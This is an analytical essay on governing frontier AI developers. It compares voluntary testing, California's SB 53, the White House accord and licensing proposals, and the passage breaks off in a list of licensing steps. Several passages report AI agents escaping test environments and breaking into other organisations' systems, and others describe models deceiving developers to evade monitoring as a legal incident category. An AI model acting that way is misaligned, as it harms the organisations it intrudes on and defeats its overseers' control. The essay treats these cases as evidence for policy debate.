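# Oversight and regulation as rival ways to control advanced AI

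## What oversight and regulation mean, and how they differ

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Specialists call these systems frontier models and the companies frontier developers. Governments can exert some control over the companies in two broad ways. They can monitor them by testing models, demanding information and sending inspectors, or restrict them with safety standards, licences and penalties. Most serious proposals do some of both, and the debate is over how much of each to use and who should carry it out.

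Oversight means gathering information about a developer or its AI systems and judging it, whether or not the overseer can then compel a change. Regulation means legally binding requirements on developers, enforced by penalties or by refusing permission. Supervision combines the two, since officials can demand unpublished information from a company and have discretion over how to act on it. The terms overlap somewhat. Real arrangements differ in who holds each of four powers: to see what a company is doing, to judge whether it is safe enough, to order a change, and to punish a refusal.

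These powers come apart easily. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them now sit in different hands, and that no structure connects them. Five common arrangements, in their simplest form, divide the powers like this:

| Arrangement | Who may see | Who may judge | Who may command | Who may punish |
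|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test | Government testers, as far as the developer agrees | Testers give a view; the developer decides what to make of it | Nobody outside the company | Nobody |
| Disclosure law | Officials and the public, for the items on the law's list | The developer, by its own criteria | The legislature, but only over what to publish and report | A court, for silence or false statements |
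| Binding safety standard | A regulator or its examiners | The regulator, against the standard | The regulator, where a model falls short | The regulator or a court |
| Licence | The licensing authority, before the activity starts | The authority | The authority, by refusing or attaching conditions | The authority, by withdrawing the licence; a court, for acting without one |
| Supervision | Supervisors, including internal papers and staff | Supervisors, using their own judgement | Supervisors, within their mandate | Supervisors, by escalating to formal enforcement |

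Britain is a clear example of voluntary testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the new body, since renamed the AI Security Institute, "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. British testing was still voluntary in August 2026, although eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the minister for AI would not rule out legislation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements are intended to produce "voluntary product improvements".

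### What developers know and governments do not

Judging, commanding and punishing all require information, and developers start with much more of it than outsiders do. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during its development and how it did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these as things that outsiders often cannot learn. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a company that publishes everything about its training data may give away intellectual property or make its model easier to attack. But it also leaves auditors and policymakers with less information for working out how the data affects safety.

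An evaluation narrows the gap a little. It is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives the people who run it. In 2023 the UK government noted that most such tests took place inside the leading companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. That is less true now. eWeek reported that by July 2026 the British institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But a tester who has a model for a few weeks still lacks most of its history, and testers may never see a model that the company keeps for its own staff.

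For models of that kind, the problem is partly legal. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The paper adds that whether a law applies to a system may depend on facts such as its training computation or capabilities, which the regulator has no authority to demand until it has shown that the law applies.

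The compute threshold, which legislators often use, runs into the same circular problem. It is the amount of training computation above which legal duties begin, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Such a number is attractive because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the same figure together with a spending test, and concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

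Incident reports, which notify officials that something has gone wrong, are another source of knowledge. They arrive only after somebody in the company has recognised the event for what it was, and developers may not know enough to do so, even though they know more than governments do. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

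### Overseeing a company and overseeing a machine

In AI law, "oversight" can also mean human supervision of a running system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge of them can spot malfunctions, guard against trusting the output too readily, override a result and stop the system with a button or similar control. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the *Article 14* page of the AI Act Documents site.

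The overseer in Article 14 is an operator, such as a clerk checking a benefits decision or a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes how operators may lose the skill to catch errors because the AI now does the work that kept them in practice. Oversight of a developer by outsiders is a different job. Even if a hospital can easily stop a system, the developer may never have told anyone about a bad test result.

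Manheim and Homewood (2025) found the terms "control" and "oversight" used so inconsistently that they proposed definitions in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They define control as measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure, such as a programmed limit or a requirement that a person approve each step. Oversight is either part of management and policy or comes after the event, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, counts as oversight, while fixing those weaknesses counts as control.

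Whether something counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector who throws out a factory's bad parts oversees the machines that made them, but if the system is the whole factory, the inspector is one of its controls. Manheim and Homewood think the distinction still matters because the choice of boundary affects how people document and manage the system. Their most useful point for governments is that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some form of control. A government tester who finds a dangerous capability in a model has overseen the developer successfully, but the developer may still release the model unless some control prevents it.

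Writers still use "supervision" and "control" in different ways. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both oversight and control. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, uses it more narrowly for a way of regulating in which public servants have strong information-gathering powers and the discretion to act on what they learn. Two documents can therefore both call for more supervision but propose quite different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "control" broadly to cover detecting a problem and challenging a decision as well as stopping it, which includes much of what Manheim and Homewood call oversight.

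### One finding under five arrangements

Suppose a large frontier developer finds, three weeks before a planned release, that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. This developer is invented, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a real episode from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

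If the only check is a voluntary test, the government learns of the finding if the company has agreed to share the model or chooses to mention the finding. The testers may learn more than the company did, because developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. The company then decides by itself whether to release the model. It has no order to appeal, and the public, which may never hear of the test, has nothing to enforce.

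A disclosure law changes who hears about the finding, and when. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the finding is not a "critical safety incident", because all four kinds on the law's list involve either actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer, so the company does not have to report it within 15 days. The company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the day of release, with redactions where trade secrets or security require them. State officials may learn of the finding sooner, either through the periodic summaries they receive about risks from internal use or from a safety employee, whom the law protects against retaliation for reporting a serious danger. The company still decides whether to release the model. If it lies about the risk or breaks its own published safety rules, only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1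 million per violation.

Under a binding safety standard, the company may still make the decision, but only within limits set by someone else. In ARI's proposal, every developer's safety framework would have to cover offensive hacking, with thresholds at which the company must act and a point at which it must notify the federal government. Government examiners would test the model themselves, and if they and the company disagreed about whether its safeguards were adequate, release would wait until they resolved the disagreement. Officials could also halt a release by emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a judge to extend it. The public could point to published standards and evaluation results, and a regulator would have a duty to enforce the standards. If the surprise had been an ability that no standard mentioned, instead of hacking, officials would have only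 the emergency order.

A licence reverses the default, because the model stays unreleased until an official approves it. The company must disclose the finding in its application or commit an offence by hiding it. After a refusal, the company can normally add safeguards and reapply, or go to court, but every week of delay costs it money. The public gains an identifiable authority that is accountable for the decision, though whether outsiders can challenge an approval in court depends on the statute. A licence that covers only release leaves the company free to run the model internally, where a model that can break into computer systems may also be dangerous.

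Under Wills's version of oversight, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at every level, so they might learn of a company's plans before it had settled on them. They might begin with informal advice about safeguards, go on to require changes or a delay, and in an extreme case revoke the company's licence. They would have the final say on release if they chose to use it. Wills grants that companies may not know in advance what will satisfy their supervisors and may suffer arbitrary decisions. The drawback for the public is that most of these conversations happen in private.

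Such privacy leaves room for regulatory capture, in which an official body tends to serve the firms it watches instead of the public. Even without bribery, officials who spend their days with a company's engineers, and who could earn far more by joining them, may become too deferential, which Wills calls a weak form of capture. The information gap makes this worse, because the people best able to judge a frontier model mostly work or have worked for a developer. The World Economic Forum article points out that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

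If the model is released and someone uses it to rob a business, the business may be able to sue the AI company under ordinary law, whichever of the five arrangements is in force. It would then face the information gap in court, because the company owns the model and holds the records of what it did. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who request evidence from them, including the model itself, its training data, internal documentation and logs of how the system behaved.

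### A matter of degree, and four positions on it

The choice between oversight and regulation is a matter of degree. Even a disclosure law is binding, because a developer that refuses to publish breaks the law. SB 53 goes further. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, so each developer writes its own safety framework. But the law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has written, and the state can punish it if it doesn't.

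Other designs combine regulation and oversight more closely. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that the law begin with broad duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and third parties closely watch how each developer meets them. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. The duty is regulation, but oversight determines nearly all of what it requires in practice. Enforcement also depends on oversight, because regulators can't enforce rules without information, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) stresses. Arrangements can also work differently in practice than their labels suggest. In August 2026, three months after CAISI had announced its voluntary agreements, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

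Four positions mark out most of the debate.

- **Watch first.** Governments should require disclosure and incident reports, test models, and hold back binding safety standards until they know what the standards ought to contain; *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supplies an argument for the disclosure part, that it lets outsiders see key company decisions.
- **Bind now.** Developers should have to meet safety standards that government sets, and perhaps hold a licence, because a company that defines safety for itself can also redefine it, an argument that ARI makes at length.
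- **Supervise.** Officials with access and discretion should decide case by case, a power that Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would reserve for fields where no other form of regulation can work, frontier AI being one.
- **Use private examiners under public authority.** Government should set the goals and let expert private bodies do much of the checking, as in the regulatory markets that Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses or the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

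Supporters of oversight and supporters of regulation disagree partly about facts. They disagree about whether an outsider can learn enough about a model, including one used only inside the company, to judge it, and whether anyone can write a safety standard that will still make sense after another year of progress. They also disagree about whether examiners, public or private, can stay independent of companies that know more and pay better. Beyond these factual questions, they disagree about what should happen when a tester finds something alarming and nobody has clear authority to act on it.

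## The case for watching first and holding back binding standards

Nobody knows for certain which safeguards make advanced AI safer. People who favour watching first see this as a reason for legislators to collect information now and write safety standards later. They disagree about how to collect it. Some want disclosure laws with penalties, some prefer companies' promises to governments, and the most sceptical would rely on existing laws, with no special regime for developers.

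### Why an early rule may be the wrong rule

One version of the argument draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, as insurers do with house fires, and uncertainty, which they can't. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, applied this distinction to the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI of October 2023. Howell counted 767 uses of "risk" in the European text and found that its few mentions of uncertainty all concerned legal uncertainty. Both documents rest on the assumption that the people who build and deploy AI systems know what dangers the systems pose. If developers are still finding out what their own models can do, a duty to document and manage known risks may produce a lot of paperwork about the wrong dangers. But Howell's remedy was to hire regulators with better judgement, so the argument counts against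 detailed early rules more than against regulation as such.

Bad rules are also hard to get rid of. Once a statute names a particular safety test, companies hire staff to run it, auditors sell certificates for it, and developers have less reason to look for a better one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the later SB 53, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

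Congress has had a similar experience with mere recommendations. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers a House task force's AI proposals "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress. The task force published them in December 2024, less than two years earlier.

In *Trust but Verify*, an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, and those who delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. Advocates of watching first would use the delay to produce evidence by making companies disclose what they know.

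Suppose a legislature must choose between two safeguards, only one of which works, and has no idea which. If it mandates one today, it has an even chance of making every company pay for something useless. If a year of incident reports would raise its chance of choosing correctly to nine in ten, waiting a year seems worthwhile. The case for waiting is much weaker if a catastrophe is likely within the year, or if the reports leave out what the legislature needs to know. The example also assumes that laws are hard to change. A legislature that could switch safeguards as soon as the reports came in would lose little by starting with a guess.

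### SB 53, step by step

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain its "trust but verify" approach: the state trusts developers, who have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

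GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text, which defines two classes of company. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large frontier developers.

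| What the company must produce | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | The public, on the company's website | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| A transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public, on the company's website | By the time of release |
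| A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| A report of a critical safety incident | All | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| A warning that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

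The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

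The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

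The list of critical safety incidents is narrower still. Tampering with a model's weights or stealing them counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft of a frontier model's weights that hurt nobody would not trigger a report. The same condition applies to losing control of a model. The other two entries are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially raise catastrophic risk.

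The events that most alarmed politicians in 2026 probably fall outside the list as well. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Unless somebody was hurt, the damage was catastrophic, or a model had deceived its developer in the way the statute describes, the companies did not have to report these incidents to California, even though the law's main purpose is to gather evidence.

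Employees are the state's other source of information. The act's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever used it a monthly update on the investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A product engineer who sees something alarming doesn't have this protection, although California's general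 whistleblower law still covers reports of violations.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the leading firms. The penalty clause also does not cover frontier developers below the revenue threshold, so a smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't require a model to be approved before release. A company needn't hire outside evaluators, but it must describe its approach to using them and disclose how far they took part. The act gives no state office the power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or delay a release. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The law relies more on trust than on verification,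 since officials check a company's claims mostly by comparing documents, waiting for whistleblowers and suing over false statements.

California's law provides for its own revision. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The Office of Emergency Services may also let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

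### The Carnegie assessment and the states that followed

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their assessment in November 2026, about a year after Newsom signed SB 53. They regard the law as an essential first step but not the final form of American AI law. They write that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They add that the state has yet to settle in practice which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports, among other choices.

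The assessment comes from people who know the law well but are too close to it to judge it impartially. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California report that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which administers much of the law, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

It is also too early to judge the central claim, that disclosure now leads to better rules later. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblowers. Until then, legislators can learn mainly from the documents that companies publish themselves.

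Other states have copied the design without waiting for those results. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. New York is stricter in some details. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count Illinois as the other state whose framework SB 53 inspired. New York dropped a binding safety standard from its bill and settled for disclosure, which suggests that legislators and governors can agree most easily on disclosure.

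### Promises to the White House

The federal government has preferred promises from AI companies to law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* on 29 September 2026 that the vice president praised the administration's approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That day President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is separate from the voluntary model review that a June 2026 executive order called for.

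Trump published the document on social media. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its description of "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into technical systems;
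- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

This resembles how large companies organise financial control, and a company that did all of it conscientiously would probably be safer. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so an auditor could truthfully approve weak controls that worked as designed. The findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send them to the government or the public.

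The signatories gave no dates in September, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed on some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment about the board is looser. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing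 their work.

A company that misses a date faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to Duball, justified self-policing by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. But that complexity is an equally good reason to doubt that outsiders could tell whether self-policing was working.

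Supporters see the accord as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start". Mascellino reports that the signatories acknowledged it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If they keep their promises, a future Congress could at least draw on some experience of what an AI safety audit involves.

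Connor Martin is less hopeful. Martin used to negotiate national-security agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies the same test to the accord and finds that its wording fails. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which isn't a promise that a company could break. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies commit to meeting regularly and setting standards and best practices. The December deadlines partly fix this problem, because an outsider can now check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't make the accord enforceable.

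### Testing by consent in Britain

Britain has relied on consent for longer, and its government has built a substantial testing body on that basis. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers of its own, so it can't demand a model or fine a company that refuses to share one. It depends less on a developer's goodwill once a model is on the market. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, produced a preliminary joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

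Britain's Conservative government made the case for waiting in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It warned that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly to technical change, and instead asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles in their own fields. In February 2024 the same government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better. The new Labour government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Two years later testing was still voluntary, which shows that a policy of waiting for better evidence can easily turn into inaction.

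Relying on consent has an advantage, though. A company may show more to a tester who can't punish it, and its engineers can discuss a half-understood flaw without first consulting a lawyer. The institute's early access to models from three leading developers is some evidence that this works, at least while the companies find the tests useful. If a developer stops finding them useful, the institute has no way to make it cooperate. Testers may also be reluctant to publish anything that would annoy the companies they depend on.

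### Relying on existing law

A more sceptical group would have no special regime for developers. Fraud, hacking and discrimination are already illegal, whatever tools people use for them. An agency that knows medicine or banking may also judge AI systems in its field better than a new office for models could. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a technical reason for focusing on use. A model that writes a phishing email often can't distinguish it from ordinary business correspondence, because the harm depends on the link the sender adds and on who receives the email. No standard for the model alone could reliably prevent phishing, so much of the defence has to be elsewhere, for instance in email filters.

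Existing law has other attractions. It applies to small developers as well as large ones and needs no compute threshold or list of incidents that might go out of date. Courts can adapt it case by case as they learn what AI systems do. Trump seemed to lean toward relying on existing law after the September meeting. Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

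But some of the harm in 2026 came from companies' own tests rather than from misuse by customers. A class action over the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents caused during an evaluation, is now testing how far existing law applies. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Hacking laws generally require that somebody knowingly broke in, which may be hard to prove when a company's software broke in during a test that went wrong. Anthropic told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harms from its chatbots.

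Even if the plaintiffs win, a court mostly acts after the damage is done. The threat of having to pay compensation deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and the disasters that SB 53 defines could cost much more than that. Existing law therefore looks adequate for frauds and ordinary accidents, where victims can sue and companies can pay, but much weaker for the rare, very large harms that most worry supporters of special rules.

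### Whether companies keep their promises

Critics of watching first object that companies keep the promises that suit them and neglect the rest. Martin argues that a company has little business reason to move staff and computing power from capability to safety unless the extra safety work pays at least as well. He adds that the companies are under financial pressure, citing Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and managers ignored them.

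The record of earlier promises gives the objection considerable support. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

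These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies do. A firm could protect its model weights well and have good reason to say little about how. But if outsiders can't tell a company that quietly kept a promise from one that broke it, the promise gives them little assurance.

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published policies. A company can publish a policy without following it, so this count is a generous measure of compliance. By then, California's legislature had stated in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made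 safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Supporters of disclosure laws can accept nearly all of this, because SB 53 was a response to it. Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators saw which parts were useful and which firms were lagging. About two years after the first frameworks appeared, California made them compulsory and breaches of them punishable. This is roughly how watching first is supposed to work. The reply is a weaker defense of purely voluntary schemes such as the accord, whose defenders have to hope that a legislature will eventually make them binding too.

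Because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" creates hardly any legal risk, unlike a promise to delay a release if a model passes a specific hacking test. The law limits this problem a little by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so the public can see a company weakening its promises. But it can't require a company to make a demanding promise in the first place.

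## The case for binding standards and licences

If a law like SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, government could set the requirements itself. People who want to bind developers now would keep the disclosure duties and add safety standards that every frontier developer has to meet. Some would also require developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

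### The 2023 proposal

Much of this thinking goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors. They started from three problems with frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Once a model is in wide use, its developer may be unable to prevent it from causing harm. Models can also spread quickly, for example when a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. Anyone who has the weights can get around the safeguards.

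From this, the paper derived three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process for setting safety standards and revising them often. The second is registration and reporting duties, which let officials see who is developing what. The third is a way to make developers comply, for which the paper listed options of increasing severity. Voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could identify and punish violations. The strictest option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and potentially to develop one. The paper did not treat licensing as essential, and it warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

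The paper also suggested what the first standards might contain. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is, let outside experts examine it, follow a set procedure that ties the terms of release to the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment if important new information came up. For frontier models, the paper floated stricter measures, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

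For a while, policy seemed to be heading in this direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in that period. Then the federal government began to oppose state regulation of frontier AI, and the emerging consensus settled on published safety frameworks, which is roughly what SB 53 requires. Licensing returned to Congress only in late 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

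### Why one careful company isn't enough

Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of work on its safeguards. If both wait, each earns $10 billion that year. If one releases immediately while the other waits, the first earns $14 billion and the second $4 billion. If both release immediately, each earns $8 billion. Whatever its rival does, a company makes $4 billion more by releasing immediately. So both do, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had waited, and their models have worse safeguards.

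The figures are invented, but the structure of the example explains why a company can sincerely ask for a rule while doing what the rule would forbid. The company benefits from the rule only if its rival has to obey it too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wrote that legislation is necessary to impose them on every company. He pointed to social media as a case where Congress had failed by letting firms regulate themselves.

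The same example shows why many supporters want more than fines. A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If officials catch half of all violations, the fine here would have to exceed $8 billion, and California's maximum is a tiny fraction of that. Refusing permission takes away the early release that made cheating profitable.

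Competition does sometimes reward caution. Hospitals and banks may pay extra for a model they trust, and an accident at one company can hurt sales across the industry. But these rewards depend on whether customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and at present they mostly can't.

A second argument is that some harms are irreversible. A company can withdraw a model if it only sells access on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights and thousands of people have downloaded them. A court can't undo an epidemic either, but an approval requirement applies before the harm occurs. Delay also does harm, since a model that helps criminals find software flaws may also help hospitals fix theirs. Still, officials can reverse a mistaken refusal a month later, which they can't do with a mistaken approval once the weights are published.

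These arguments persuaded a broad coalition. On 16 September 2026, consumer groups, AI safety organisations, the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies and others wrote to the leaders of the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked that any federal framework empower "the government, not AI companies," to set mandatory and enforceable standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They saw voluntary transparency as progress, but limited to what the companies allow.

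Public rules also appeal to the companies themselves, because a developer bound by a published rule knows in advance what it must do and can ask a judge to strike the rule down. It has no equivalent remedy against a phone call from an official. Public rules are meant to bind every firm alike, but their reach abroad is limited. American licensing can keep a Chinese company from selling its model in the United States, but it can't stop the company from training the model or posting the weights on a foreign website.

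### From application to refusal

No federal statute yet requires a licence to release a frontier model. But regulators have approved drugs and other hazardous products for decades, and licensing AI would probably involve similar steps.

1. The developer notifies the authority that it is training a model large enough to need approval. Without such notice, officials can't plan their tests or know who ought to be applying.
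2. Before release, it submits an application with its risk assessment, test results, a description of the safeguards and a plan for monitoring the model in use.
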